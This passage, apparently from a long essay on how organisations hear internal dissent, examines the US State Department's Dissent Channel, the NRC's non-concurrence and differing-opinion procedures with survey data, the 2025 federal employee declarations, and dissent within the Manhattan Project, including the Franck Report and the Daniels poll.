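| 1994–2000 | 45 | 6.4 |
| 2001–2008 | 40 | 5.0 |
| 2009–2010 | 21 | 10.5 |

The department received one dissent message in 2002 and one in 2008. Ahmed told The Foreign Service Journal (2022) that the department received more than a dozen in the year to early 2022.

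Bird attributes the peak under Carter to an administration that encouraged use of the channel, or at least did not stigmatise it. That is probably right, but by Bird's account as many as a dozen of the record year's messages came from Purcell, who was in Melbourne and whose embassy would not forward his reports. That is perhaps a third of the year's total.

Officials at the time gave two competing explanations for the decline, and the figures are consistent with either. Alfred Atherton, who ran the Foreign Service's personnel system in 1984, thought it might be a sign of success, because people were getting their views into option papers and meetings. John Reinertson, who had just finished a year as the Open Forum's chair, thought staff were afraid.

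### What the messages changed

The clearest success on record came from an officer in Panama, who wrote that the Pan-American Highway was dangerous enough for the department to warn American travellers, and warning signs went up. Bird found that none of the other messages in his list had changed policy.

One of the two dissent messages that came closest to succeeding was sent in 1984 by an officer in Geneva, who objected to a rule that US delegations must oppose every new item in any United Nations budget. The rule would have required them to vote against a study of human rights in Soviet-occupied Afghanistan that the Reagan administration would have welcomed. The assistant secretary who had made the rule opposed the message and another assistant secretary supported it, so the question went twice to more senior officials. They kept the rule but let the US ambassador to the UN make exceptions.

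The other message came from junior officers at the US mission to the UN during the Carter administration. They opposed a decision to vote for seating the delegation of the Khmer Rouge, whose regime had killed a large part of Cambodia's population. Don McHenry, a senior diplomat there, disagreed with them but thought their argument deserved a hearing and helped them redraft the message. It persuaded Secretary Cyrus Vance for a while, but the East Asia bureau, which did not want to alienate friendly governments in the region, then changed his mind back.

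In both cases the message made progress only after a senior official took it up. The famous messages mostly had no such supporter, and they opposed decisions that a president had already made or strongly favoured.

The Congressional Research Service names one exception, a 1992 message about the war in Bosnia that later leaked and that people have credited as an impetus to the Dayton peace accords. But the accords came three years later, after the massacre at Srebrenica and a NATO bombing campaign, and those events surely did more to bring them about. Diplomats also used the channel to oppose the Iraq war in 2003 and 2004. Three of them resigned, and the policy did not change.

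In 2016, 51 diplomats used the dissent channel to call for a more assertive US military role in Syria. A draft of their memo leaked, and the Obama administration did not change its policy. The following January, about a thousand people signed a dissent message against President Trump's first ban on travel from seven mainly Muslim countries. The New York Times printed a version, and the White House spokesman, Sean Spicer, responded that the signers "should either get with the program, or they can go." The State Department's manual prohibits discouraging anyone from using the channel, but Spicer worked for the White House, not the department.

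Kopp thinks so many signatures defeat the channel's purpose, which was to hear from individuals who know a subject and have failed to get their view through. He argues that a memo with a thousand signatures is certain to leak and then becomes a political statement aimed at the public, a kind of contest that civil servants usually lose. His argument is persuasive as far as influence goes, but a person who signs with 999 others is much harder to punish than Purcell was, which may be why people sign.

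The largest recent message followed the same course. Shortly after Trump returned to office in January 2025, his administration froze nearly all foreign aid and began to dismantle USAID. More than 700 people signed a protest to Secretary Marco Rubio, arguing that the cuts would endanger Americans abroad and leave a vacuum for China and Russia to fill, according to Humeyra Pamuk's Reuters story, *Hundreds of US diplomats join letter to Rubio*. The text was in the press by early March. The Bulwark's *Hundreds of State Dept. Officials Sign Dissent Cable* called the message a last-minute attempt to save the agency. On 1 July the State Department took over what remained of USAID's programmes, according to The Foreign Service Journal's *OIG Flags Gaps as State Formally Absorbs USAID* (2025).

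Ten of the message's authors later won an award for constructive dissent from their union, the American Foreign Service Association (AFSA). The Foreign Service Journal (2026), which the union publishes, credits the message with prompting inquiries in Congress. One of the winners, Andrea Capellán, said in the journal that the Secretary of State had publicly denied the message's existence. Another, Eric Burkett, was proud of having taken part "no matter how fruitless it appears to have been." Staff at other agencies, including the National Institutes of Health and the Environmental Protection Agency, published their declarations of dissent that year without a confidential stage.

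### Did the channel contain dissent?

In *Dissent in the Kissinger Era*, the historian Hannah Gurman (2011) argues that the channel has worked roughly as its founders wanted. It has done little to affect foreign policy, which in her view reflects its success at quelling dissent in a way the public could support. The Nixon administration could present itself as welcoming disagreement while moving it out of public view. The administration most feared that diplomats would repudiate its policies in public, and the channel let them write confidentially to the Secretary instead.

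Much of the early record supports her. In November 1971 The New York Times suggested that the department had designed the channel to curb leaks, and in instructions issued that month the department asked that dissent remain in-house, at least at first. In 1984 some Open Forum members complained that it was widely seen as a tool for letting off pressure. When they took their reform proposals to a general meeting, Secretary George Shultz arrived late and gave a short speech about not leaking dissents to the press.

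The great majority of the 404 messages in the department's retired files did not leak. The well-known messages did, but they are well known because they leaked, so they are weak evidence against her.

Gurman's argument also assumes that dissenters would have done something more effective if the channel had not existed, which is harder to show. Resignations fell from hundreds in the Vietnam years to three over Iraq. Kopp attributes the difference mainly to the mood of the country. He argues that there were no mass street protests in 2003 comparable to those of 1970, and that no senior official led the way by resigning on principle. This slightly overstates the contrast, since very large crowds marched against the Iraq war, but campuses were far quieter and there was no draft. The channel may have kept some people from resigning, but nobody has counted how many.

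Defenders of the channel point to its age and to effects that outsiders cannot see. According to The Foreign Service Journal, dissents have led officials to adapt policies or change their timing, brought other offices into a discussion, and influenced how leaders thought about the same problem years later. These effects are plausible, but the article cannot give recent examples because the recent files are still classified. The channel's age is even weaker evidence that it works.

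In 2022, Ahmed said that some of that year's messages had given leaders more confidence to make changes they were already considering. Others had prompted a second look without leading to the change the author wanted, and in the remaining cases the leadership disagreed and explained why. He also said that Secretary Antony Blinken read every message and every reply. Even in this favourable account, no message had started a change that the leadership was not already considering.

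The best evidence for indirect influence is a message about Afghanistan from the summer of 2021. Before it arrived, Policy Planning had almost nothing to do with Afghanistan and no officer assigned to it, because other parts of the department were handling the policy review. Ahmed told the investigators that working on the response quickly led his staff to think through what would follow a Taliban takeover, including whether to recognise a Taliban government and how to pursue terrorists in Afghanistan. This work was only a small part of the government's planning and came very late, as Kabul fell on 15 August.

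### How the Open Forum became a lecture series

In its first years, the Open Forum was more ambitious than the Dissent Channel. Its chair, an elected junior or mid-level officer, could monitor the Channel and had a say over the replies. The chair was the only check on the office that wrote the replies, but the Forum was part of that office.

In 1983, Reinertson thought Policy Planning's draft reply to a dissent about sanctions on Poland was inadequate. He wrote to the Secretary directly, without showing the memo to Policy Planning's head, Stephen Bosworth. Bosworth's assistant complained to Bird that Reinertson had come into the job telling people it was adversarial. Reinertson thought the rules entitled him to go to the Secretary directly.

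After his term ended, some members drew up 17 proposals. They wanted the Forum moved into the Secretary's own office, with a separate budget, a full-time chair who could attend the Secretary's staff meetings, and a promise that the Secretary would read every dissent personally. Bird expected senior officials to resist giving an elected chair that much influence, and he seems to have been right. By 2004 the State Department's web page for the Forum, *Secretary's Open Forum*, mainly described a chair, still elected by employees, who invited speakers to present different viewpoints. Such talks are useful, but they have no deadline and don't commit anyone to anything.

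The Forum lapsed at some point after that. In 2022 Ahmed announced a plan to relaunch it, and the department did so later that year. The Foreign Service Journal (2023) reported that the new chair, Leslie Thompson, was a member of the Policy Planning Staff and planned conversations on topics such as economic statecraft and space. The Foreign Service Journal also reported that Blinken appeared in July 2023 to discuss fentanyl. These events sound useful, but none was an argument about a decision the department had made.

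If the Forum's chair still had to clear each Dissent Channel reply after the relaunch, she was a member of Policy Planning checking her own director's work. While the Forum was dormant, perhaps nobody was checking the replies.

### What the duty to reply was worth

The State Department's experience supports the idea that a duty to reply keeps a forum alive. The Open Forum depended on energetic volunteers and an interested Secretary, and when these ran short, nobody had an overdue task to remind them that it had stopped. A single message to the Dissent Channel gives a named official a task with a deadline, so the channel could receive only one message in a year and still be working the next. But this evidence comes from two forums in one organisation, and the channel had other advantages, since it costs almost nothing to run and every administration since Nixon's has been able to point to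 it.

The duty to answer also survived being ignored. When Boyatt protested against Secretary Henry Kissinger's policy on Cyprus in 1974, he lost his job as head of the Cyprus office within days and waited five months for an answer, which was only an acknowledgement. Having a rule that someone is responsible for seems to matter for a forum's survival, even if that person sometimes breaks it.

The usual view is that a duty to reply gives dissent no extra influence, and the fate of the famous messages mostly supports this. A reply can simply restate the policy. One ambassador described the response to a dissent on Sudan as "typically mealy-mouthed." The Afghanistan case is a partial exception, because drafting an answer forced an office to study a problem it had been leaving to others. That kind of influence is small and depends on the drafters taking the question seriously.

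In 2026 the channel still exists on paper. The State Department's *Review of official and personal capacity public communications* (2026), a set of rules dated 2 September, requires employees to submit for advance review anything they want to say publicly about current foreign policy, even a social media post. It exempts messages in the "internal dissent channel". The rules illustrate Gurman's argument well, since they make public disagreement slow and risky and leave the confidential route open.

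Fewer people may know about that route. Orientation for new employees no longer covers the channel, according to a New York Times report summarised in AlterNet's *US diplomatic capacity is being 'decimated from within' as morale plummets*. The 1998 rules had made ambassadors responsible for telling their staff about it. AlterNet also relayed a Politico report that promotion now depends partly on "fidelity" to the administration's goals. An appraiser could mark a dissenter down on that criterion without mentioning the dissent, a penalty the manual tried to prevent.

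AFSA surveyed its active-duty members in August and September 2026 and received 1,061 responses. In its report, *Trust is Gone* (2026), some respondents described pressure to make their reporting fit Washington's political views, and unwelcome news that went unreported. The union is openly hostile to the administration, and unhappy members were probably the most likely to respond. But its estimate that the Senior Foreign Service shrank from about 1,200 people to 725 between January 2025 and October 2026 does not depend on who responded. The dissents that got furthest in earlier decades had a senior official willing to argue for them, and the department now has far fewer senior career diplomats who could.

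## Review panels and what happens to those who use them

An engineer at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) who disputes an agency decision can get a panel of three specialists, normally including someone she suggested, whereas a diplomat who writes to the Dissent Channel gets a letter back. Disputes at a nuclear regulator are often technical, and a panel can check the calculations as well as the argument. The agency has surveyed the people who used its procedures, so there is some evidence of what happened to them afterwards.

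Staff can object formally in two ways. They can refuse to sign a document while it is still a draft, which the agency calls *non-concurrence*. Once the agency has settled its position, they can file a *differing professional opinion*. An employee whose objection fails at the draft stage may raise it again after the document comes out.

### Refusing to sign a draft

At the NRC, staff sign a document as it moves up the management chain. *Chillin' at the NRC* (Lochbaum, 2015) describes an inspection report on the Oconee plant in South Carolina that ten inspectors and supervisors reviewed. David Lochbaum was then a nuclear engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the agency. A reviewer who disagrees with a draft can ask to have her name taken off it. Her supervisor has to tell the other reviewers why, but nobody has to respond to her objection.

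The procedure in NRC (2020) begins when an employee formally refuses to concur with a draft document. It is open to people who wrote the document, contributed to it or were assigned to review it, but not to contractors. The employee must normally have tried to talk through the disagreement first. She gives her reasons on a form, says what she would do instead, and ticks a box if she wants a written evaluation. Her supervisor reads the form and may join the objection. A coordinator agrees a summary of the issues with her and writes the agency's response. The form then goes with the draft to everyone who has already signed, and any of them may withdraw their signature.

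This gives a junior employee a little blocking power. The document normally cannot go out until a senior executive has approved the response to her objection, and managers may not hold her responsible for the delay. But that executive is normally the direct superior of the person who signs the document. If she eventually concurs, the published document does not show that she objected, although the agency keeps the form.

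Outsiders see some of these disputes. When staff asked for clarifying statements in an assessment of a planned new type of reactor, the NRC published their form with the final letter in July 2014. Managers may also keep a form private. A more recent objection concerned a change in how inspectors decide whether a fault at a plant is more than minor. The NRC staff sent the objection and the response to the commissioners, who head the agency, but published neither. One commissioner approved the change in a published vote.

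### Challenging a settled position

Under rules the NRC issued in July 2023, a person filing a differing professional opinion describes the agency's position, explains why she thinks it is wrong and what could happen if the agency keeps it, and rates the issue for urgency, safety significance and complexity. She may list the people she would like on the panel. She can file through a manager who conceals her name, but the programme does not accept anonymous opinions. The NRC changed the timetable in 2026.

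A programme manager and the director of the Office of Enforcement screen the filing. They can reject an issue the agency has already considered, unless there is significant new information, and they may first bring the filer and the decision-maker together to try to settle it.

A review panel normally has three members. The chair is a senior executive or adviser, usually from another office, and never the boss of the employee who filed the dissent or her boss's boss. Nobody with authority over her should sit on the panel, nor, where possible, should anyone who helped form the position she disputes. The members agree a written summary of the issues with her and keep to it. They can read any records they need and interview anyone they like, but they are not supposed to consider her motives or qualifications. Tarrant, the lift engineer, would have done well before such a panel because it could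 have asked for her full wear record.

The decision is less independent than the hearing, because the panel's report is not binding and the head of the office that issued the disputed document normally decides. The office head must explain the decision to the filer in writing. If she loses, she has 15 business days to appeal to the executive director for operations, the agency's top career manager, or to the commissioners if her office reports directly to them. The appeal does not require a second panel, and the appeal decision is final. Contractors cannot appeal. Whatever the outcome, the filer must carry out any work the decision assigns her.

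The agency lists closed cases on an internal site. If the filer asks, managers consider releasing the file to the public, without her name if she prefers, but they may refuse. NRC (2014) described the agency as the only one with a similar process that published summaries of its decisions.

### The inspector at Diablo Canyon

The best-known differing professional opinion came from Michael Peck, who had been the NRC's senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the coast of central California. In 2008 scientists discovered a fault, the Shoreline, just offshore. In January 2011 the plant's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, reported that three nearby faults, including the Shoreline, could shake the site with accelerations of about 0.6 to 0.7 times that of gravity.

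The NRC had two benchmarks for the plant. Engineers had to show, on cautious assumptions, that it could shut down safely after shaking of 0.4 g. For the Hosgri fault, which geologists had found after construction began, the benchmark was 0.75 g, and the agency had accepted less cautious assumptions. Both sides accepted the company's new estimates but disagreed about which benchmark applied. Peck argued that the estimates exceeded 0.4 g, so the company had to pass the stricter test or stop running the plant. His managers replied that the estimates were below 0.75 g, a test the plant had already passed.

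According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC and Nuclear Power Safety in 2014*, an inspector at the plant, evidently Peck, submitted several non-concurrences about its readiness for an earthquake. In July 2013 he filed a differing professional opinion. A panel found no immediate safety problem, and in May 2014 the office director rejected the opinion, which Peck appealed. That August the Associated Press obtained and reported on the document, and in September the executive director rejected the appeal. The agency then released the file.

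The case took almost 14 months, and the plant kept running. Peck got the hearing by specialists, written reasons and appeal that the procedure promises. He may have been wrong, in which case the panel did its job. The Union of Concerned Scientists, however, wrote that the NRC had responded with harassment and intimidation, and that Peck had been through multiple investigations, none of which found wrongdoing, and now faced significant barriers to his career. This is a critic's account, and an agency can have legitimate reasons to investigate an employee. But colleagues outside the case could not easily have told a legitimate investigation from a reprisal.

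### What the users said

The Office of Enforcement, which runs both routes, surveyed people who had refused to concur, and the results became public in 2014. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* reported that 75 per cent said they had received poor performance reviews afterwards, 63 per cent felt excluded from work activities, 25 per cent thought they had lost promotions, and 25 per cent said supervisors or colleagues had verbally abused them. Only 32 per cent thought the agency had fully considered their views before deciding. The agency's inspector general had substantiated several of the complaints about performance reviews.

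Government Executive did not report how many people answered. The figures of 25, 63 and 75 per cent match two, five and six people out of eight, but no number of people out of eight gives 32 per cent. The questions about harm therefore probably went to a smaller group, perhaps only those who had already said that they suffered for objecting. If that group had eight people, the 25 per cent who reported verbal abuse were two people, not a quarter of everyone who refuses to concur.

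People who filed differing professional opinions were far more content. The NRC received 28 of these opinions between 2004 and 2014 and surveyed the 12 filers who still worked there. Nine replied, and all of them said management had heard their views. Eight said they had been treated fairly, seven said the process had added value to the decision, and six had received an award for filing.

These figures leave out anyone who had already quit. Of the nine people who replied, one did not report fair treatment. If the three who never replied also felt mistreated, the total is four out of 12, or a third. If the 28 opinions came from 28 different people and the 16 who had left all felt mistreated too, the total is 20 out of 28, or 71 per cent. If everyone who wasn't heard from was satisfied, it is one in 28, or 4 per cent. The survey is consistent with anything between 4 and 71 per cent. Answers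 from volunteers can show that something happened and describe how, but they can't show how often it happens.

The inspector general's surveys of the whole staff largely avoid this problem. Lochbaum reports 2,269 respondents in 2005, 3,404 in 2009 and 2,981 in 2012, and response rates were typically near 80 per cent. In 2012, 15 per cent of staff said they would be unwilling to file a differing professional opinion. Another 18 per cent thought doing so could harm their careers, and 46 per cent were unsure. Most of these people had never filed anything, so the surveys measure the chilling effect and not what happens to those who object. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC and Safety Culture* quotes an employee in a focus group who described the unwritten policy as "you will not — not concur."

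Lochbaum compared the 2012 results with a survey of workers at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant where corrosion badly damaged the lid of the reactor vessel. About 70 per cent of the plant's workers felt free to raise concerns with management, and 69 per cent of NRC staff were willing to use the agency's formal routes. The questions differed, so the comparison is rough, but it is awkward for the NRC, which kept Davis-Besse shut until 2004 partly because the plant's safety culture had not recovered.

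In 2018 Renee Pedersen, who had managed both routes for years, completed a study of reprisal for the Office of Enforcement. The version in NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) concludes that the data did not prove that reprisal was pervasive or that the workplace was chilled, but that fear of reprisal might be stopping employees from speaking up. Pedersen treated the perception of reprisal as no less important than actual reprisal.

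*NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018) describes a study by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that counted five possible reports of reprisal in three years. The study also cited a 2015 survey in which 68 per cent of staff said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation, and 20 per cent had heard of someone who met a negative reaction within the past year. Lochbaum called the agency a chilled workplace by its own definition, which requires only that several people perceive a risk.

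The agency had blacked out some figures to protect the people who answered. Lochbaum obtained an uncensored page and worked out from its percentages that nine filers had replied in 2013, the number the NRC had published four years earlier. Every answer for 2016 was 0 or 100 per cent, so there may have been only one respondent, who reported suffering for having filed.

The NRC later told Congress that the study was "not a consensus product", but that the agency was acting on seven of the study's nine suggestions (*Report to Congress on the Status of Addressing and Implementing the Recommendations*). One suggestion was a neutral way to look into claims of retaliation. At least that one seems to have been adopted, since the 2023 rules refer to a policy for handling such claims.

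### Faster answers

In March 2026 the NRC shortened both of its routes for dissent, the non-concurrence and the differing professional opinion. Staff use them about ten times a year or fewer, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Non-concurrences had taken 59 business days, and the new target is 11 to 15. The target for differing professional opinions fell from 135 business days, which the agency had not always met, to between 11 and 21. Staff now use a screening tool to rank objections by their importance for safety, and the agency spends more effort on those that rank higher. Staff also check whether the agency has dealt with the issue before, and the people who handle a case work on nothing else until they finish.

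Mike King, the executive director for operations, argued that many of the disputes had little to do with safety and that the agency should not "spend years resolving an issue if it's not that important." Congress had asked for something similar in the ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law meant to speed up nuclear licensing. *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture* (Lutz and Cole, 2025) reports on a workshop whose participants had praised the differing-views processes but had also wanted the effort spent on each dispute to match its safety significance. The participants included five former commissioners and four former executive directors, but only two risk analysts and one engineer, so most were people who had received objections in their jobs. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which held the workshop, wants new reactors licensed more quickly.

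Dissenters also have good reason to want a fast review. An answer in three weeks may arrive while the agency can still easily change course. A fast review also spares the filer from being known to colleagues for 14 months as the person with the open case. Taking panel members off their other work so they can decide sooner is plainly sensible.

The old timetable allowed 135 business days: 10 for screening, 10 for attempts to settle, 10 for choosing the panel, 75 for the panel's work and 30 for the decision. The new maximum is 21, less than the 30 once allowed for the steps before a panel could start. The agency tried the new process on two non-concurrences and finished them in 7.5 days on average. Two cases are very few, neither was a differing professional opinion, and the result measures the speed of the answers, not their quality.

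The screening tool is a greater risk to cases like Peck's than to trivial disputes.

 

Someone has to rank an objection's importance before anyone has examined it, and its importance is often what people disagree about. Peck's objection hardly mattered under the managers' benchmark of 0.75 g, but it could have led to the plant being shut under his own benchmark of 0.4 g. A screener who started from the agency's position would have ranked it low.

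Panels also need specialists who had no part in the disputed decision, and the NRC now has fewer of them. FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* reports that Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months, many of them senior experts, and hired 59.

### Whether it pays to speak

An employee deciding whether to object can compare what she expects to gain with what she expects to lose. She will speak if:

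*p* × *V* + *s* > *r* × *L* + *h*

*p* is the chance that her objection changes the decision, *V* is the value of that change to her, and *s* is the satisfaction of having spoken up. The terms that weigh against filing are *r*, the chance of reprisal; *L*, the harm reprisal would do her; and *h*, the time and trouble of filing.

Suppose Tarrant values outcomes in weeks of her own pay. She would give up 20 weeks' pay to see the brake lining replaced and one week's pay for a clear conscience. Filing takes a week of her evenings, and losing a promotion would be as bad as losing 30 weeks' pay. These numbers are invented. The table's starting value for *r*, 0.18, comes from the 18 per cent of NRC staff who feared for their careers, although that figure is a share of people, not a probability.

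| Tarrant's beliefs | *p* | *r* | Expected gain | Expected cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small chance of success, some risk | 0.10 | 0.18 | 3.0 | 6.4 | Silent |
| Risk of reprisal halved | 0.10 | 0.09 | 3.0 | 3.7 | Silent |
| Chance of success tripled | 0.30 | 0.18 | 7.0 | 6.4 | Speaks |
| No reprisal, but no chance of success | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Indifferent |

With a one-in-ten chance of success, she speaks only if she puts the risk of reprisal below about 7 per cent (2 ÷ 30). The 46 per cent of NRC staff who were unsure about their careers may well put it higher. In this example, tripling her chance of success does more than halving the risk of reprisal. Other numbers could give a different result, but this one fits the 1981 survey in which federal employees cared more about getting results than about protection.

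She also leaves almost everyone who uses the lifts out of her calculation. If a worn lining would cost other people the equivalent of 10,000 weeks' pay, her one-in-ten chance of preventing it is worth 1,000 weeks' pay to them. She stays silent to save herself 3.4 weeks' pay. A host that wants to hear from her has to change what she herself stands to gain or lose by speaking up, because she doesn't weigh the public's losses.

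The NRC's revision could make staff more or less willing to file. If faster handling saves Tarrant half a week of trouble, a fall in her chance of success from 10 to 7.5 per cent would cancel the benefit. The effect therefore depends largely on whether staff believe that a three-week review can still change a decision.

### The public declarations of 2025

In 2025 employees of several US agencies skipped or gave up on the internal routes and published their objections to the Trump administration's policies. A public letter can raise *p* by bringing in journalists and Congress, and one might expect a long list of signatures to lower *r*.

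More than 300 staff of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, issued the Bethesda Declaration on 9 June to object to cancelled grants and political interference in science. About 90 gave their names. The title alluded to the Great Barrington Declaration, a 2020 protest against Covid lockdowns that the NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, had co-written. He said respectful dissent was productive and met some of the signers in July. In November the NIH put one of the organisers, Jenna Norton, on leave.

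The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reacted much more harshly. On 30 June some 170 employees signed a declaration of dissent by name, and about 100 more signed anonymously. Within days the agency put about 140 of the named signatories, roughly four in five, on leave while it investigated, citing a "zero-tolerance" policy towards staff who undermined the administration's agenda. It began dismissing some of them in late August. In December six former employees challenged their dismissals before the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal workers, arguing that the agency had punished them for protected speech.

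Although NASA has a formal dissent process, nearly 300 current and former employees backed the Voyager Declaration in July, more than half of them anonymously. They warned that budget cuts and pressure on staff were putting safety at risk. No mass suspension like the EPA's followed.

Staff of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) sent their Katrina Declaration to Congress on 25 August, a few days before the twentieth anniversary of the hurricane. They warned that cuts and inexperienced leaders could lead to another disaster on that scale. More than 180 current and former employees signed, about 35 of them by name. The next day FEMA began putting named signers on leave, about 30 in all.

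Federal law protects employees who disclose a substantial danger to public safety, but it generally does not protect disagreement with a policy. A letter like the one FEMA employees signed contains both disclosures and disagreement. FEMA's investigators concluded that whistleblower law covered the signers, and at the start of December the agency let 14 of them return to work. The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees FEMA, put them back on leave the same day, saying that officials had reinstated them without authority.

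## What members are allowed to know: the Manhattan Project

The panel that heard Michael Peck's case at the NRC could read any record it needed, but the scientists who built the first atomic bombs did not have that access. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project for the US Army, decided what each of them could know and whom they could tell. They still argued, first about how to build the bomb and later about whether to use it, and his rules shaped both arguments.

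### The colloquium at Los Alamos

General Groves divided the project into compartments. Workers learned only what they needed for their jobs and could discuss their work only with designated supervisors, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission. Compartments limit what any one spy can steal, and Anthropic made a similar choice in 2026 when it narrowed the group that sees its unredacted assessments of catastrophic risk. Compartments also suited Groves because, as *The Manhattan Project* recounts, he wanted scientists to spend all their time on the bomb.

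When work is split into compartments, people cannot correct or plan around what they cannot see. In 1943 the leaders of Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, complained that they could not schedule their research because forecasts of uranium and plutonium deliveries were vague and contradictory. Their director, Robert Oppenheimer, did not get permission to visit the production plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, until that November. After the war the physicist Leo Szilard told a Senate committee that compartments had delayed the bomb by 18 months, a figure that nobody can really check.

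Oppenheimer accepted tight controls on information leaving Los Alamos, but he wanted scientists there to talk freely with each other. The laboratory started a technical colloquium, which soon met every week. Groves complained that it involved too much discussion of the whole project, and Oppenheimer answered that it was good for morale. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* describes their compromise, which allowed scientists to attend but not technicians. Groves also banned discussion of production schedules and of engineering details at the other sites, although Los Alamos needed this information.

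A person needed a scientific degree or equivalent training to be admitted to the meeting. Anyone who came regularly would get a fairly complete picture of the laboratory's problems and progress, which was the purpose. Speakers protected the most sensitive material by avoiding tactical matters or leaving out figures.

Groves's worry was reasonable, but the compromise did not keep out spies. At least two scientists at Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, had the training that the rule required and were passing bomb designs to the Soviet Union.

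The colloquium's value as a place for criticism is harder to establish. It was difficult to justify on narrowly technical grounds, and it probably did more for the sense of common effort than for the design. A meeting on ordnance in April 1943 provides better evidence of the value of hearing dissent. Most of the laboratory expected to set off the bomb by firing one piece of nuclear material into another, as in a gun. Seth Neddermeyer was almost alone in preferring implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze a sphere of the material from all sides. After he presented his analysis, the laboratory began work on implosion almost at once, at first as a fallback. By the end of the war it was the laboratory's largest programme, and the Nagasaki bomb used it.

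Thorpe and Shapin's *Who Was J. Robert Oppenheimer?* (2000) describes continual disputes at Los Alamos over who could talk to whom and about what. Many of the scientists credited Oppenheimer personally with keeping the place open and collegial. He left after the war, but the colloquium continued without him. A former staff member recalls in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *A Long Ago Los Alamos Colloquium* (2024) that it was still meeting on most Tuesday mornings in about 1970.

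### Robert Wilson's meeting

Robert Wilson, a pacifist before the war, led the group that ran the laboratory's cyclotron, a particle accelerator. While the laboratory was being organised, he asked Oppenheimer why the Russians were not involved, and Oppenheimer changed the subject.

In *Robert R. Wilson's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, recorded in 1982), Wilson recalled putting up notices for a meeting on the impact of "the gadget", as the scientists called the bomb. He thought this was between January and April 1945. Oppenheimer warned him that he would get into trouble with army intelligence and suggested it might be wiser not to hold the meeting. Wilson replied that it was none of their business and invited him.

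About twenty people gathered in Wilson's building to discuss why they were still making a bomb when Germany was nearly beaten. Oppenheimer came and dominated the discussion. He pointed out that the countries founding the United Nations would soon meet in San Francisco, and asked whether it would be good for them to organise the peace without knowing that such a weapon existed. The scientists also suspected that the military would keep the bomb secret after the war unless someone had demonstrated it dramatically. The group generally agreed that they should build and demonstrate the bomb.

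The meeting was called to question the work but ended by endorsing it. The argument that persuaded the attendees depended on the bomb being ready in time for the San Francisco conference. The conference ran from 25 April to June, and the first test took place on 16 July. Some of them may have known that the bomb was unlikely to be ready, but Groves's ban on discussing production schedules probably made this harder for the others to see.

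### The Franck Report

Scientists at the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago had more direct access to the government. Their leader, Arthur Compton, sat with Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence on a scientific panel that advised the Interim Committee, a group of officials and science administrators under Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. On 1 June 1945, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), the committee concluded that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Compton briefed the Chicago staff the next day.

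Seven of them, chaired by the physicist James Franck, formed a committee on political and social problems. *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that the bomb could not stay secret, because scientists abroad already understood the basic physics. Other countries might have their own within ten years. Only an international agreement could then prevent an arms race, and few governments would trust a country that had built such a weapon in secret and used it without warning. The committee therefore recommended that the United States demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island in front of representatives of the United Nations. The United States might still use it against Japan afterwards if the United Nations and American public opinion approved.

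In a less familiar part of the report, Franck and colleagues also argued that if there was little hope of an agreement, the United States should postpone even a demonstration, because a test known to have worked would start the arms race sooner. They wrote because they were among the few citizens who knew about the danger, and did not claim to be authorities on policy.

The report reached Washington on 12 June, and two days later Compton took copies to Los Alamos for the other members of the scientific panel. On 16 June the panel told the Interim Committee that scientists disagreed, but that it could propose no technical demonstration likely to end the war. It saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use." The same paper, *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (1945), recommended telling Russia, France and China beforehand that the work had made considerable progress.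 On 21 June the Interim Committee reaffirmed its decision.

Franck's group had received a hearing of sorts within five days, although the panel did not address its answer to them. All four panel members were senior figures in the project and were already advising the committee whose conclusion Franck was disputing. The NRC's present rules would have kept them off the panel if anyone else was available. In 1945 hardly anyone else was, because few scientists outside the project knew that the bomb existed.

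A military censor later altered every copy in ink. The committee had written that the bomb was a million times more destructive than the rocket bomb, and the censor changed this to a thousand. He also softened a warning against leaving the decision to military tacticians and blotted out one sentence. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists first published the report, with cuts, on 1 May 1946.

### The Daniels poll

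In July, Compton asked Farrington Daniels, the director of the Chicago laboratory, to find out what its scientists thought. In *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, Daniels (1945) reports that he took the questions to eight section chiefs, who showed them to some of their staff one at a time. Each voter put the number of their preferred option in an envelope, and Daniels had every copy of the questions returned and destroyed.

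His memo dates the vote to "Thursday afternoon, July 18", but 18 July 1945 was a Wednesday. Thursday 12 July is more likely and fits the account in JF Ptak Science Books (2008), which places the poll before the test explosion. Daniels estimated that the 150 voters were about two-thirds of the eligible scientists.

Secrecy affected even the question. According to Foreign Policy In Focus' *If They'd Listened to the Scientists*, it asked how the United States should use "any new weapons that may develop" in the war against Japan. It did not mention an atomic bomb. The options, slightly shortened, were these:

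| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the weapon in the way most effective in making Japan surrender at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Give a "military demonstration in Japan", then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
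| 4. Give a public experimental demonstration but make no military use of the weapon | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the weapon as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

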